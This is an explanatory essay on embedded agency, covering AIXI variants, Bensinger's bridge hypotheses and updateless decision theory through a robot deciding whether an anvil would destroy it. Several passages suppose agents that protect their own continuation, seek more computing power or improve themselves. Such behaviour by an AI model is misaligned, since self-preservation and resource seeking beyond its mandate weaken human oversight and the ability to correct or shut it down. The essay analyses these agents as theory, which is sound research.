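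The theorem assumes that the agent always recalculates correctly. A real robot would have to recalculate with the same processor that had failed, so it could detect the fault only after the fault had passed. If someone pressed Armstrong's button for an hour and then released it, the robot would find an hour of 0s where it would have chosen 1s. While the button stayed down, its recalculations would be reversed too, so the record would look normal. Wyeth raises a related worry about approximations of AIXI, which improve with more computing power. After an upgrade, such an agent might mistake its earlier, poorer choices for corrupted ones and conclude that it should seek still more computing power. He could not prove whether this would happen.

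### From an electrode to an anvil

Wyeth argues that this agent would avoid the anvil if its engineers prepared it properly. Before giving it powerful motors, they would let it study the outside world and would tamper harmlessly with its processor. The tampering would cause mismatches between the agent's choices and its actual actions. These mismatches would follow the laws of physics, so the agent would give more weight to environments in which those laws determine when its choices take effect. Such a rule takes few extra bits to specify once the laws are given. It implies that crushing the processor would corrupt every later action, perhaps leaving the agent with zero reward forever.

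In the earlier example about ports, the program whose output port fails with the processor was 30 bits longer than the program whose port survives, so it had a billionth of the weight. An ordinary AIXI treats its processor's wrong decisions as its own actions, but the off-policy agent treats them as failures of the port. If the port does not depend on the processor, the arm should follow the recalculated choice whatever the engineers do. The program with the surviving port must therefore encode each mismatch between the arm's movement and that choice as a separate glitch. At 10 bits per glitch, three mismatches cancel the 30 bits, and five make the failing port about a million times as probable as the surviving one.

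Wyeth expects that the agent would not go further and conclude that physics alone moves its body, a conclusion that would leave it with no reason to prefer any action. Wyeth's reason is that physics is a poor guide to what an AIXI will choose, while the recalculation gives the answer exactly. In Wyeth's phrase, the agent "believes it has free will exactly when it has free will", because the hypothesis that its choices control its body predicts better as long as the processor works and worse when the processor malfunctions.

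### Tampering with oneself and watching others

Wyeth concedes that the off-policy agent can learn about its place in the world only by noticing how interference affects its own performance. He thinks, but is not certain, that it cannot come to consider that it might be part of the universe "merely by observing the existence of computers". He cannot think of a case where this would cause a practical problem. One might be an agent that had watched a thousand twins break but whose engineers had never tampered with it.

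When engineers tamper with the agent, it can compare what its body did with what it would have chosen. It cannot do this for a twin, even if a jack gives it all the twin's percepts. Working out what it would have chosen is part of the agent's decision procedure, which none of its hypotheses is powerful enough to contain. If radiation makes a twin smash a window, the agent learns that machines of this build smash windows in radioactive rooms. Programs with surviving ports and programs with failing ports predict this equally well. Their predictions differ on what the agent's own arm will do when radiation hits its own processor, and only tampering with the agent can test them.

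Tampering with the agent's hardware also gives it limited evidence, because the tampering has to be harmless. From an electrode, the agent can learn that a small disturbance corrupts a few of its actions before control returns. To expect that an anvil would end its control permanently, it needs a rule about what heavy blows do to processors like its own, which it can learn safely by watching its twins. The few corrupted actions would give it a reason to apply that rule to itself. Together, the two kinds of evidence make Xia's proposal of barely safe hardware changes considerably stronger.

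### One prediction for actions and percepts

The off-policy agent still treats its choices as coming from outside the world, and learns only what happens to them afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter also studied a more direct repair, which they call joint AIXI. It applies a single Solomonoff prior to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts. Its prediction for the next percept is

$$\xi(e_t\mid a_1e_1\ldots a_t)=\sum_i w_i(a_1e_1\ldots a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid a_1e_1\ldots a_t)$$

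where $w_i$ is the weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$. The weight depends on the agent's actions, including $a_t$, the one it is now considering. A hypothesis that predicts the agent's behaviour well gains weight, and taking an action counts as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

As a result, a model of physics without ports now gains from predicting AIXI's actions, as Tim Freeman suggested it would. In joint AIXI, a program that treats each choice between two actions as a coin toss needs one bit per choice, while a program that derives the choices from physics and is right nine times in ten needs about 0.47 bits. Over 1,000 choices, the physical program saves about 530 bits, in addition to the 60 it saves by having no ports.

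Wei Dai's objection, that a belief in physics alone cancels out of AIXI's decisions, no longer holds either. Suppose that joint AIXI gives physics alone a weight of 0.99, as in the earlier example, and that the physical program gives a 10% chance that the processor will drop the anvil, with a total reward of 0 if it does and 8 if it does not. The other 1% is on surviving ports, with actions decided by coin toss and rewards of 10 for dropping and 8 for refraining. If the agent drops the anvil, the value is

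$$\frac{0.99\times0.1\times0+0.01\times0.5\times10}{0.99\times0.1+0.01\times0.5}\approx0.48$$

and if it refrains, the value is 8. The belief in physics now affects the decision, because the agent asks what the world would be like if its processor turned out to be one that drops anvils.

Twins could contribute to this directly, since one physical program would cover both them and the agent's own processor. The agent would also have a new reason to connect its percepts to a machine. Earlier, that connection added 40 bits to a program, and only disturbances in the agent's own stream could offset them. A joint program that locates the machine to predict its actions saves about half a bit per choice, so it recovers the 40 bits after about 75 ordinary choices. Once it has located the machine, it needs few more bits to find the camera.

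Joint AIXI's way of planning may undo some of this. It evaluates whole sequences of actions, such as dropping the anvil and then raising its arm. Because a crushed robot can't raise its arm, treating the second action as evidence rules out the hypotheses in which the anvil destroyed the robot and leaves those in which it did little harm. An agent that plans one step at a time and predicts its later actions avoids this mistake. Wyeth prefers one-step planning for his own later design because it does not assume that the agent will control all its future actions.

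### A world that only copies

It is also unclear how well joint AIXI learns. No computable program generates its actions, so standard theorems about Solomonoff's predictor do not apply to the combined sequence. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Their example is an environment that returns whatever bit the agent has just sent, as Everett does when it copies Alice. They show that for some sequence of actions, the joint distribution never settles on the right prediction, and the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct copies falls towards zero. AIXI's mixture always assigns that run at least some fixed positive probability. Any such sequence of actions must be uncomputable, but it is still surprising that a universal predictor can fail to learn such a simple rule.

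If the designer rescales the predictions so that they always add up to 1, joint AIXI no longer fails and learns any deterministic environment whose percepts never run out, whatever actions the adversary picks. So in the copying world, the missing probability was going mostly to programs that stop producing output, rather than to the wrong bit. On Martin and colleagues' interpretation, joint AIXI without the rescaling would keep predicting some chance that it was about to die, even though the world only copied bits.

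Rescaling stops the agent from expecting silence without good reason, but it also rules out that expectation even when the agent has good reason for it. The agent could then represent its death only as an endless run of blank percepts. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but think it unlikely. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the bad sequence of actions itself.

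### Agents that fit inside their own hypotheses

The adversary is needed only because AIXI is more powerful than anything in its hypothesis class. In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) called the absence of equally powerful systems from AIXI's environments "a pretty fundamental flaw". They fixed this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the oracle.

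A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 more than half the time, then do the opposite. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out that a Solomonoff-style predictor built this way could model an environment that contains the predictor. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, constructed a class of strategies that includes every computable one and the best responses of agents who are uncertain which strategies in the class they face. They also showed that an ordinary computer can approximate the results ever more closely, but with no way to tell how close it is. The agents still need unlimited computing power, as *Embedded Agency* notes.

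Reflective AIXI could therefore model a working twin exactly. But it still receives its actions as input, so without further changes it has no more reason than AIXI to conclude from its twins breaking that it could break too.

The oracle may even make it harder to represent death as missing probability. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* uses it to fill in that missing probability, so that every prediction adds up to 1. A program that stops outputting percepts then still predicts some percept, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which one. As with the rescaled version of joint AIXI, the agent would have to expect blank percepts instead of no percepts.

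### Uncertainty about one's own policy

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of assuming, as AIXI does, that it will always choose the best one. Self-AIXI has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy, which it learns from its past actions. At each step it picks the action that would be best if it then behaved as predicted. In the paper's experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

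Self-AIXI could learn to stay out of radioactive rooms, because it can predict that it will misbehave there, but it would probably have to enter one first. Meulemans and colleagues call it a fundamentally decoupled agent because its percepts change only the weights on hypotheses about the environment, and its actions change only the weights on hypotheses about its policy. Seeing ten twins misbehave in such rooms therefore does not raise the probability it assigns to misbehaving there itself.

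Wyeth thinks the separation matters less if both sets of hypotheses can use a reflective oracle. One hypothesis about the policy could then be a joint model of agent and world, which predicts the agent's next action from everything the agent has seen, including its twins. If this model predicted the agent's ordinary actions well, it would gain weight, and Self-AIXI would start to apply what it had seen happen to others. Wyeth showed that the two kinds of prior differ by at most a constant factor, so the difference should matter little in the long run. But the factor can be enormous, and an anvil might destroy the agent before it had seen enough evidence to overcome the difference.

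The proof that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI had two gaps. It required the agent's hypotheses to include its own policy, but did not give a class of hypotheses for which this was true. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct such a class. The proof also assumed that the agent would be "sensible" about actions it does not take. Wyeth illustrates how this assumption can fail with an agent that swims very well and wants to cross to another island. Once in the water, it could choose either to swim or to sink. If it doubts that it would swim, it may never jump in, and so never find out. An agent that planned the whole crossing would jump, but could not take into account that radiation might interfere with its strokes. Wyeth offered a theorem that enough trust in oneself leads to nearly optimal behaviour, but later marked its proof as broken.

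*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes to do without the second assumption by making the agent occasionally act at random. At each step, with probability $\tau$, it picks one of its actions uniformly at random. This is dangerous for a robot holding an anvil over itself. If $\tau$ is one in a thousand and dropping the anvil is one of ten actions, the robot has a 63% chance of dropping it within 10,000 steps, whatever it has learned from its twins.

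### Universes that include the agent

In 2025, Wyeth and a group at Google independently combined joint prediction of actions and percepts with hypotheses powerful enough to contain the agent. Wyeth's version, self-reflective AIXI, uses a reflective oracle and plans one step ahead. In the radioactive room, it can predict that its later actions will differ from the ones it would want. If a fault always swaps two of its actions, it learns which result follows each choice and picks the result it prefers.

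Meulemans and colleagues call each of their agent's hypotheses a universe, a single program that generates the agent's behaviour and everything around it. They prove that a Solomonoff prior over such programs links beliefs about the agent to beliefs about its surroundings, whichever universal machine the designer picks. This is because a program can reuse code. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 bits to describe and a world containing its twin takes 1,500. A program for both can use the agent's code twice, and might need only 1,510 bits instead of 2,500. The prior therefore strongly favours universes in which the agent and the twin work the same way.

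In the earlier calculation about ten broken twins, the agent had to start with some belief that one law covered both itself and the twins. Here the prior supplies that belief. The theorem concerns similar behaviour, but the same saving in program length should apply to breakdowns, because a program that describes only once how the processor works, including what stops it, needs extra code to exempt the agent. A universe can also lose probability at the agent's turn, not just at the world's, at least where no oracle fills in the missing probability. After seeing what happens to crushed machines, the agent could then predict that it would take no further action if it were crushed.

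Meulemans and colleagues say that their requirements for a theory of embedded agents leave out the possibility that the environment modifies an agent's policy, as an anvil dropped on the agent would. Their main guarantee is that the agent's predictions converge on the truth for the history it lives through, if the true universe is among its hypotheses. An agent that never drops an anvil on itself gets no such guarantee about what would happen if it did. Its belief about that would depend on its prior and on what it had seen happen to others.

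## Bridge hypotheses: beliefs about which physical thing one is

An agent whose hypotheses describe whole universes still has to work out where in the universe it is. If it models a room with ten robots of the same build, and its only data is a stream of camera images, it cannot tell which robot to keep away from the anvil until it connects the images to one of them. Bensinger's bridge hypotheses are beliefs about this connection.

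### Rules, axioms and hypotheses

An agent may model the world in terms of atoms, voltages or tiles, while its data are colours or sounds. To check the model against the data, it needs a rule for matching the two, which *Building Phenomenological Bridges* calls a bridge rule. The rule is a bridge hypothesis if the agent holds it with some probability and can revise it, and a bridge axiom if the designer has fixed it permanently.

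AIXI has only an axiom: whatever one of its programs prints at a given step is what AIXI will sense at that step. Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, writes out the same axiom for his toy agent Alice, who perceives whichever digit, 0 or 1, the environment outputs. AIXI can revise its beliefs about everything inside the program, but not this axiom. The axiom does no harm as long as the world only sends AIXI symbols, but an anvil can also destroy the machine AIXI runs on.

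A designer could use a more realistic axiom, such as that the agent's percepts are the voltages in a particular chip. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* advises against this as well. Designers are not certain how a machine's percepts arise from physics, and building a machine that cannot doubt the axiom does not make up for that uncertainty. A true axiom may also become false when the hardware is upgraded.

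Bridges can cover more than the senses: they can also link a decision to the movement it causes, or identify an experience with a physical state. In one example, an AI that knows its own data as 1s and 0s looks at its transistors through a microscope and finds that each has either a positive or a negative voltage. It still has to learn only whether positive means 1 or 0, so the remaining bridge takes one bit to specify.

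### Cai and the coloured tiles

The essay's toy agent, Cai, sees colours in groups of four. It has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY (C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta) and has to predict the next group.

Cai starts from the assumption that it is the black tile in the middle of a grid of three tiles by three. Every tile is black, white or grey, and what a tile does next depends only on the tiles directly above, below and beside it. Cai guesses that the four colours in each group show its neighbours to the south, west, north and east, in that order. (Cai "guesses" and "assumes" only in the sense that it weights its predictions as though these things were true.)

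Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen. They differ in how they explain the cyan that appeared in the north in the third group. Under hypothesis A, the northern tile really turned black for a moment. Under hypothesis B, the tile was grey, and Cai misperceives grey tiles to its north.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | The same, except that grey in the north looks cyan |
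| Physics | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades |
| Next four colours | CYCM | CMCM |

Hypothesis A has the simpler bridge, and B has the simpler physics. The last row comes from running each set of rules forward one step. Under B, there is now a grey tile in the north-west corner, where Cai cannot see it, and it is about to turn the western tile grey. The next group of colours will therefore rule out one hypothesis, B if the west is yellow or A if it is magenta.

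So Cai cannot decide how its senses work without also deciding what is in the corner. A robot that misjudges how its percepts depend on its hardware is in the same position, but it may be wrong about an anvil, which could destroy it before it gets any more percepts to learn from.

### Apricots, sensations and drowned gravity

An agent could simplify its physics much further by moving all the complexity into the bridge. In the essay's extreme case, the universe consists of a single apricot, and each of the apricot's atoms has a separate bridge to some complicated experience. Such an agent could account for any past, but it could not learn from its twins, because this view reduces them to more entries in a list.

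A reader of the essay described a similar agent, which believes that it is a rock and uses a long, contrived rule to translate the rock's atoms into its experiences. The reader pointed out that the rule would fail within a few steps, because it was tailored to experiences the agent had already had. The agent would have to keep replacing it with a longer one, and if it learned at all, it would soon conclude that it was the robot. Bad bridges of this kind therefore pose little danger to an agent that penalises complexity and keeps observing.

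An agent that insists on a very simple bridge hypothesis makes the opposite mistake. The simplest rule is that a thing exists exactly when someone experiences it, so the world consists of objects shaped like the agent's own sensations. If only the agent has experiences, it can't properly describe its own death under this rule, because nothing would exist once it stopped experiencing things. A robot that understands that an anvil could destroy it should instead expect the rest of the room to stay as it was after the robot stops working.

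*Bridge Collapse* contrasts dualism with an error made by TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976. In one of its stories, Henry Ant fell into a river and his friend Bill Bird rescued him, but "Gravity drowned." The program represented falling as one character moving another, so it treated gravity as a character that had entered the river with Henry. Gravity drowned because the program had no information that it could swim or had friends to rescue it.

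TALE-SPIN put gravity and ants in the same category. A reasoner that made this mistake about itself might try to calculate the angular momentum of the string 000110. A dualist separates thoughts from objects so completely that it never considers whether 000110 might be the state of some of its transistors. Bensinger wants agents to keep the two categories but connect them, so that thoughts and transistors remain different kinds of entries in the model even if a thought entry and a transistor entry refer to the same thing.

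### The inference with a bridge in it

In *Bridge Collapse* Cai gets a body. The grid is now nine tiles by nine, and Cai is the block of nine in the middle, with a sensor on its left and a motor on its right. A Cartesian Cai might expect to go on seeing colours even if every tile of its brain changed state. A Cai with good bridge hypotheses could predict that the colours will stop when an anvil flattens the sensor. Bensinger does not spell out how it would get there from watching others, but for a robot among its twins the reasoning would go like this:

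1. When an anvil crushes a machine of this build, the machine stops computing.
2. My experience is the computation in this casing, which holds a machine of this build.
3. So if an anvil crushes this casing, I will have no experience.

The twins supply the evidence for the first premise, and the second is the bridge. In symbols, the agent's percept at time $t$ is

$$e_t=b\big(m_c(s_t)\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world, $m_c(s_t)$ is the state of the machine in casing $c$, and $b$ is the bridge, which turns the state of a machine into a percept. Ten broken twins can tell the agent that an anvil turns $m_c$ into rubble. They cannot tell it what $b$ gives for rubble.

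If $b$ must always return a percept, the agent has to expect one, whether static, darkness or the clearer view that Bensinger's AIXI expected. Darkness is still a percept, since a working robot receives a black picture when its lens cap is on. The agent can expect its own absence only if $b$ can also return "no experience", so Bensinger requires bridge hypotheses to allow for an agent having no experiences at all.

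A bridge like this would fix the weak point in matheist's proposal, in which machines plug into a crushed twin, read garbage and learn to expect garbage themselves. An agent with the right bridge could attribute the garbage to a damaged socket. The twin is no longer computing anything, so the signal from its socket isn't what the twin perceives and doesn't show what the agent would perceive if it were crushed.

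Evidence for the second premise has to come from the agent's own machine. Suppose the agent compares 20 bits of its memory with the voltages that a scanner reads from the transistors in its casing, and all 20 match. The match was certain if its memory is those transistors, but had only about a one-in-a-million chance if its memory is somewhere else and has no connection with them. However, the match is no evidence against a mind that is somewhere else but stays synchronized with the transistors. Flipping a transistor and finding that the memory has changed would be evidence against that, but only if the agent had a separate record of the memory's earlier contents.

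No safe test can rule out a bridge that ties experience to the casing only until the casing is destroyed, so the agent has to rely on its prior, as with the late exception in the example of the broken twins. A rule that experience is whatever this casing computes needs no further clause about what happens after the casing is destroyed. It loses this advantage if the designer writes bridges in a language in which every state yields a percept by default and "no experience" is an exception that takes extra bits to specify. Bensinger's objection to halting programs, that they need extra bits, then applies to his own proposal too.

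Bridge hypotheses are beliefs about the world, so choosing a more convenient one does not change what happens to the agent. Readers of *Building Phenomenological Bridges* discussed a man who declares that only people who win the lottery are him. He will still wake up as someone who lost and remembers making the declaration. Likewise, a robot that decides to identify with its twin across the room will not be protected from a falling anvil.

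The bridge hypothesis also does not determine the agent's goals. In *Bridge Collapse*, Cai's goal is to turn as many tiles as possible grey. It protects its sensor because it expects to be bad at making grey tiles if it cannot see. If Cai expected someone else to make more grey tiles in its absence, the same bridge hypothesis would give it a reason to remove itself.

### A world program and a locator

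One reader of *Building Phenomenological Bridges* thought that AIXI would find such a bridge by itself, as code much like that for Wei Dai's input port. If the state of the universe at time $t$ is a computable function $S(t)$, AIXI would predict $f(S(t))$, where $f$ is the code that reads AIXI's inputs off that state. The reader called $f$ AIXI's phenomenological bridge. Yudkowsky replied that he agreed with everything in the comment except its closing remark that AIXI would behave much as humans do.

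This AIXI's predictions about an anvil depend on what $f$ returns when the machine is gone. The reader considered a machine that stores its inputs in a row of capacitors. If $f$ gives the strength of the electric field at certain points, it still returns a value after the capacitors are destroyed, because a field has some strength everywhere. If $f$ has no value, the reader expected AIXI to fall back on other models. An AIXI whose rewards had been unusually low might then expect them to rise toward the average, and so favour its own destruction.

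Different locators can agree perfectly until the anvil falls. Here are three that an agent might use in a room of 1,000 robots, with what each implies for the agent's percepts afterwards:

| How the program finds the agent's percepts | What it gives after an anvil crushes the agent's machine |
|---|---|
| Read the field at certain points inside casing 7 | Whatever field remains in the rubble |
| Search for a working machine in casing 7 and read its inputs | Nothing, because the search never ends |
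| Find the working machine nearest the door and read its inputs | The view from another robot |

If we read missing probability as Martin and colleagues do, only the search in the second row amounts to an expectation of death. The locator in the last row would lead the agent to expect to carry on as one of its twins. That locator might also be the shortest. Picking out one casing among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so if "nearest the door" takes only 6, it starts with 16 times the weight of a locator that picks out the casing.

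The agent can test that locator without breaking anything by rolling away from the door. If its camera then shows the view from its own casing instead of the view from the robot now nearest the door, the locator is wrong. Moving does not tell the other two locators apart, because both follow the casing.

### Separating the bridge from the pointer

*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025) divides the locator again. (SI is Solomonoff induction, prediction based on the Solomonoff prior.) The post supposes that a good model of the world has three parts: physics, a bridge that can be pointed at any region of space and time to find out what it is like to be there, and a pointer to the region that is oneself. This assumes that other regions can contain experiences too, and that the bridge works the same way everywhere, as a physical law does.

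That assumption would let an agent learn about itself from its twins. A locator that reads only the agent's own percepts can't be applied to a twin, but a general bridge has to give the correct percepts for every robot. The agent can read a twin's voltages with a scanner and its percepts through a jack, then check whether the bridge correctly maps the voltages to the percepts. After testing the bridge on 999 twins, the agent would apply it to its own casing by changing only the pointer, which takes about 10 bits. If the bridge gives no experience when pointed at a crushed twin, it also gives none for the agent's own casing in the same state.

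The post notes that a bridge that can apply to others does not have to. Someone could hold one theory of experience for themselves and another for everybody else, so the post adds a separate premise to rule this out. An agent that reads its twins' percepts through a jack has some reason to accept the premise, since one bridge for all the machines is shorter than two, but an agent that sees its twins only from the outside does not get a shorter hypothesis by extending its bridge to them.

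The post's main argument is that a Solomonoff reasoner should prefer a physicalist bridge to a computationalist one because the physicalist bridge is shorter. On a computationalist theory, experience depends entirely on what a brain or machine computes. On a physicalist theory, in the post's sense, experience is some fairly simple physical phenomenon, such as a pattern in the electromagnetic field. A computationalist bridge has to include a way of finding the computation in the physics, which may mean describing logic gates, machine code and several further layers, and every layer adds bits. According to the post, the argument comes from a talk by the blogger cube_flipper. The post's author does not accept the conclusion and suspects that there is a short definition of what it means for a physical thing to carry out a computation, though nobody has yet found one.

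A robot's bridge hypothesis affects whether it can infer its own mortality. If experience is a computation, it stops when the computation stops, as the mortality inference requires. If experience is a feature of the electromagnetic field, there is still a field in the rubble, so the bridge needs an additional rule about which fields contain no experience. An agent that preferred the shortest bridge might leave out this rule and expect its experience to continue after death with different content. The computationalist bridge also has a difficulty, because if a twin is running exactly the same computation, crushing one casing does not end it. The inference therefore depends on the words "in this casing" in the second premise.

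Commenters on the post disagreed about whether complexity should count here. One argued that if experience follows necessarily from the physical facts, the program that generates the world should not be penalized for the added complexity of a bridge. But a predictor has to output percepts, so it needs code to derive them from physical facts, whichever metaphysical view is right.

That code can be long. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) describes how it has to translate something like a quantum wavefunction into pixel values, and the agent's actions back into signals in a machine. The post considers the reply that even a thousand extra bits soon stop mattering, because a Solomonoff predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes before it predicts as well as the longer program. That is a good answer when the agent can survive its mistakes, but a single wrong prediction about the anvil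 can destroy the agent before it has a chance to improve.

### Whether AIXI lacks anything

If AIXI's programs can contain locators, it is not obvious what Bensinger's bridge hypotheses would add. He maintains that all of AIXI's flexibility lies in which programs it considers and "none of it in the range of self/program equivalences it can entertain". AIXI can evaluate only whether a program will print a 3, not whether a 3 that it senses is identical with a certain string of bits inside that program.

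The outermost link is an axiom, but AIXI can revise the locator inside the program. It can replace a locator that reads the wrong camera with one that reads the right camera, just as Cai can choose between A and B. For ordinary percepts, AIXI and an agent with bridge hypotheses can express the same predictions.

The locators differ in what they predict after the machine is destroyed. Cyan argued in the comments on Bensinger's essay that programs in which AIXI survives its own smashing must treat the part of the universe that runs AIXI as special, and so must be longer. itaibn0 replied that every program AIXI takes seriously already treats that part as special, since it is where AIXI's inputs and actions are. Each is right about some locators. As Cyan thought, a program that searches for a working machine needs an extra clause to continue the percepts after the anvil falls, but a program that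 reads the field at certain points doesn't, because it reads those points whether or not the machine is still there.

The commenter V_V doubted that the contrast between Cartesian and naturalistic agents was fundamental. V_V wrote under *Bridge Collapse* that people start out as intuitive dualists and revise their view once they have seen enough evidence. This is good evidence that an agent need not start with the right bridge hypothesis, but people could only revise their view because they could entertain the alternative. Bensinger had told V_V that naturalistic reasoning covers everything useful about the physical conditions for one's computations, not just when one will die. An agent might therefore learn to avoid anvils and still misjudge an upgrade to its memory.

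### Reading glasses and retinas

The commenter laofmoonster asked where a bridge hypothesis specifies that one end of the bridge is a self. If AIXI holds a magnifying glass in front of its camera and everything appears upside down, it can check that gravity still points the same way and conclude that the glass flips the picture. It then has a hypothesis about how the world relates to what it sees, but AIXI is still as Cartesian as before. A retina is also a filter, so laofmoonster asked what distinguishes it from reading glasses, and how an agent with several filters could tell which were inside it.

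One answer is to consider the effect of removing each part. Without the magnifying glass, the robot sees the room the right way up. Without the lens, it sees a blur, and with the camera cable cut, it sees black. All of these are percepts. If the second premise of the mortality inference is true, removing the processor leaves no percept, not even a black one. The "self" end of the bridge is the part whose loss makes $b$ return "no experience". If a bridge always returned a percept, it would have no such end, and laofmoonster's objection to it would be correct.

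The agent can safely experiment on its own glass, lens and cable, but for the processor it has to rely on its twins and on the general bridge. The agent may also have no sharp boundary. Alex Flint, another reader, imagined an AI made of gears and pulleys and asked in what sense anyone could separate its internal information processing from the rest of the world. He suspected that the line existed only in our model of the machine. If an anvil crushed half the gears, the agent would need the bridge to predict whether it would have a dimmer experience or none.

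### The missing prior

Nobody has defined a prior over bridge hypotheses, and according to *Bridge Collapse*, even how these hypotheses should work in principle is an open problem. The choice of prior can determine which hypothesis Cai initially favors. Suppose hypothesis A needs 10 bits to describe its bridge and 40 to describe its physics, while hypothesis B needs 18 and 20. If every bit counts equally, B is 12 bits shorter and starts about 4,000 times as probable as A. If the designer distrusts complicated bridges and counts their bits four times, the totals are 80 for A and 92 for B, so A starts about 4,000 times as probable as B.

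Cai can correct a bad choice by looking west. The robot can't correct a bad choice about the anvil, so its survival may depend on how heavily the designer penalises complexity in bridge hypotheses relative to complexity in physical ones. A heavy penalty on complex bridges would count against a bridge with a special clause for life after the anvil, but also against one that has to recognise computations.

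A designer could avoid part of the problem by leaving out hypotheses in which anything non-physical has experiences. kokotajlod objected to this in a comment on *Bridge Collapse*, citing the example of a simulated world whose simulators live under quite different laws. Bensinger agreed that an agent should in principle be able to consider such hypotheses, but he doubted that anyone could formalise a general openness to every kind of world and suspected that in practice designers would have to exclude some. An agent built that way would accept its mortality more readily, but partly because its designer had ruled out the alternatives, which brings back a bridge axiom in a milder form.

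### Whether an agent could drop its bridges

In January 2014, Bensinger asked whether an agent could do without bridge hypotheses. They are awkward and look dualistic. If the world is purely physical, we might expect an agent that fully understood the world and itself to describe everything in one vocabulary.

He answered that learning needs one process that delivers new information and another that changes in response. If Cai had only the first, it would see colours forever without expecting anything. With only the second, it would have a picture of the world that it could never improve. With both but no bridge, it would see colours but never use them to update its picture of the world. The two processes can run on the same hardware and obey the same physics, but the agent still has to relate them.

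A reader of *Building Phenomenological Bridges* objected that bridges are only a matter of format. Cai could write either of its hypotheses as a single program that prints colours, with no separate bridge, and the predictions would all be the same. This is correct for any one hypothesis. But when the agent weighs many hypotheses, the format affects which of them are short, and so which predictions the agent favours about events it has never experienced, which always include its own destruction. The only way Bensinger knew of that might avoid bridges altogether was updateless decision theory, in which an agent does not update hypotheses at all.

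## World models with no explicit bridge

In updateless decision theory, an agent avoids the bridge by starting from whole universes and working out what in each one depends on its decision. Wei Dai explains the idea with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Anyone who knows this can predict that a computer searching for a solution will never find one, whatever the computer is made of. The output of a decision algorithm for a given input is also a mathematical fact, so it has consequences wherever a physical system runs that algorithm.

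The agent therefore does not need to know which robot it is. It asks what each possible universe would be like if its algorithm gave one output instead of another. In the version that Yudkowsky writes as an equation, the agent chooses a policy $f$, which lists an action for every possible sequence of inputs. Roughly, it picks

$$f^*=\arg\max_f\sum_w P(w)\,U(w,f)$$

where $P(w)$ is the weight of universe $w$, and $U(w,f)$ is how good $w$ would be if the algorithm computed $f$. The weights never change. What the agent sees only determines which line of the policy it follows.

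### Why the agent leaves the anvil alone

Dai objects that AIXI cannot choose between actions using a model of physics that has no ports. This objection does not apply to his own theory. A program that computes the universe also computes the robot's processor, and an updateless agent can consider what would follow if the algorithm in that processor had a different output.

In the earlier example, the 0.99 weight on physics alone cancelled out, so the 0.01 weight on surviving ports determined the decision. For an updateless agent, physics alone might instead be worth 0 if the algorithm drops the anvil and 8 if it refrains. Surviving ports still make the two actions worth 10 and 8. The totals are then 0.1 for dropping the anvil and 8 for refraining, so the agent refrains because of the weight on physics alone.

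A commenter on one of Bensinger's essays described the same reasoning in words. The agent searches each universe for structures that depend on its output and finds that far fewer would exist after the anvil fell. Unless it has very strange preferences, it gives that outcome a low value. It would also see that building a faster version of itself would let its later outputs affect more of the world, so it could improve itself as well as protect itself. The condition about preferences matters because losing influence is bad for the agent only if it would have used that influence for something it values.

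### The same decision in two places

An updateless agent treats a twin running the same algorithm as another instance of its own decision. Suppose two such robots each hold an anvil over themselves and receive exactly the same input, and each robot's future work is worth 8. The algorithm gives a single output for that input, so dropping the anvils would destroy both robots and lose 16. Neither robot has to treat its twin's choice as evidence about its own.

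A broken twin still matters to an updateless agent, because the agent's policy can depend on what it sees. Suppose anvils are solid in half of the universes the agent considers and painted foam in the other half, and somebody always drops one on a twin before the agent has to choose. Dropping a foam anvil on itself would be worth 10 to the agent.

| Policy | If anvils are solid | If anvils are foam | Average |
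|---|---|---|---|
| Always refrain | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Always drop the anvil | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Drop it only if the twin survived | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The agent chooses the last policy, so it behaves as though it had learned from the twin, even though it still gives each kind of universe a weight of one half.

This agent would have trouble even stating the exemption "anvils stop my twins but not me", which made ten broken twins useless as evidence. The exemption makes no sense if "me" means an algorithm that runs in all the machines. The agent could consider laws of physics under which anvils don't break casing 7, but that is a claim about a casing, and a prior that favours simple laws will give it little weight.

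### What Dai thought solved and Yudkowsky did not

In the comments on the same essay, Dai asked Bensinger whether he was spending a lot of time on a problem that somebody had already solved. Any generally intelligent agent must be able to judge whether a physical system is carrying out a given computation, or it could not use mathematics to predict what computers do. Dai thought an agent with this ability could find its own decisions in the world in the same way, without special hypotheses about its experiences. Bensinger answered that this would be extremely good news, but he and several others did not understand the theory well enough to be sure.

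Yudkowsky agreed that the theory plausibly answers one part of the question and listed what it leaves open:

- which universes to consider, and with what weights
- how to recognise the processes in a universe that are equivalent to the agent
- how to reason about large objects without simulating their atoms
- how an agent made of parts should modify itself
- what counts as an input if nobody has drawn the boundary of the senses in advance

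Dai accepted that the weights were an unsolved problem. He hoped that reasoning about large objects would follow from a good theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts one has not had time to work out. Yudkowsky was sceptical, and compared this to expecting the one correct prior to follow from probability theory.

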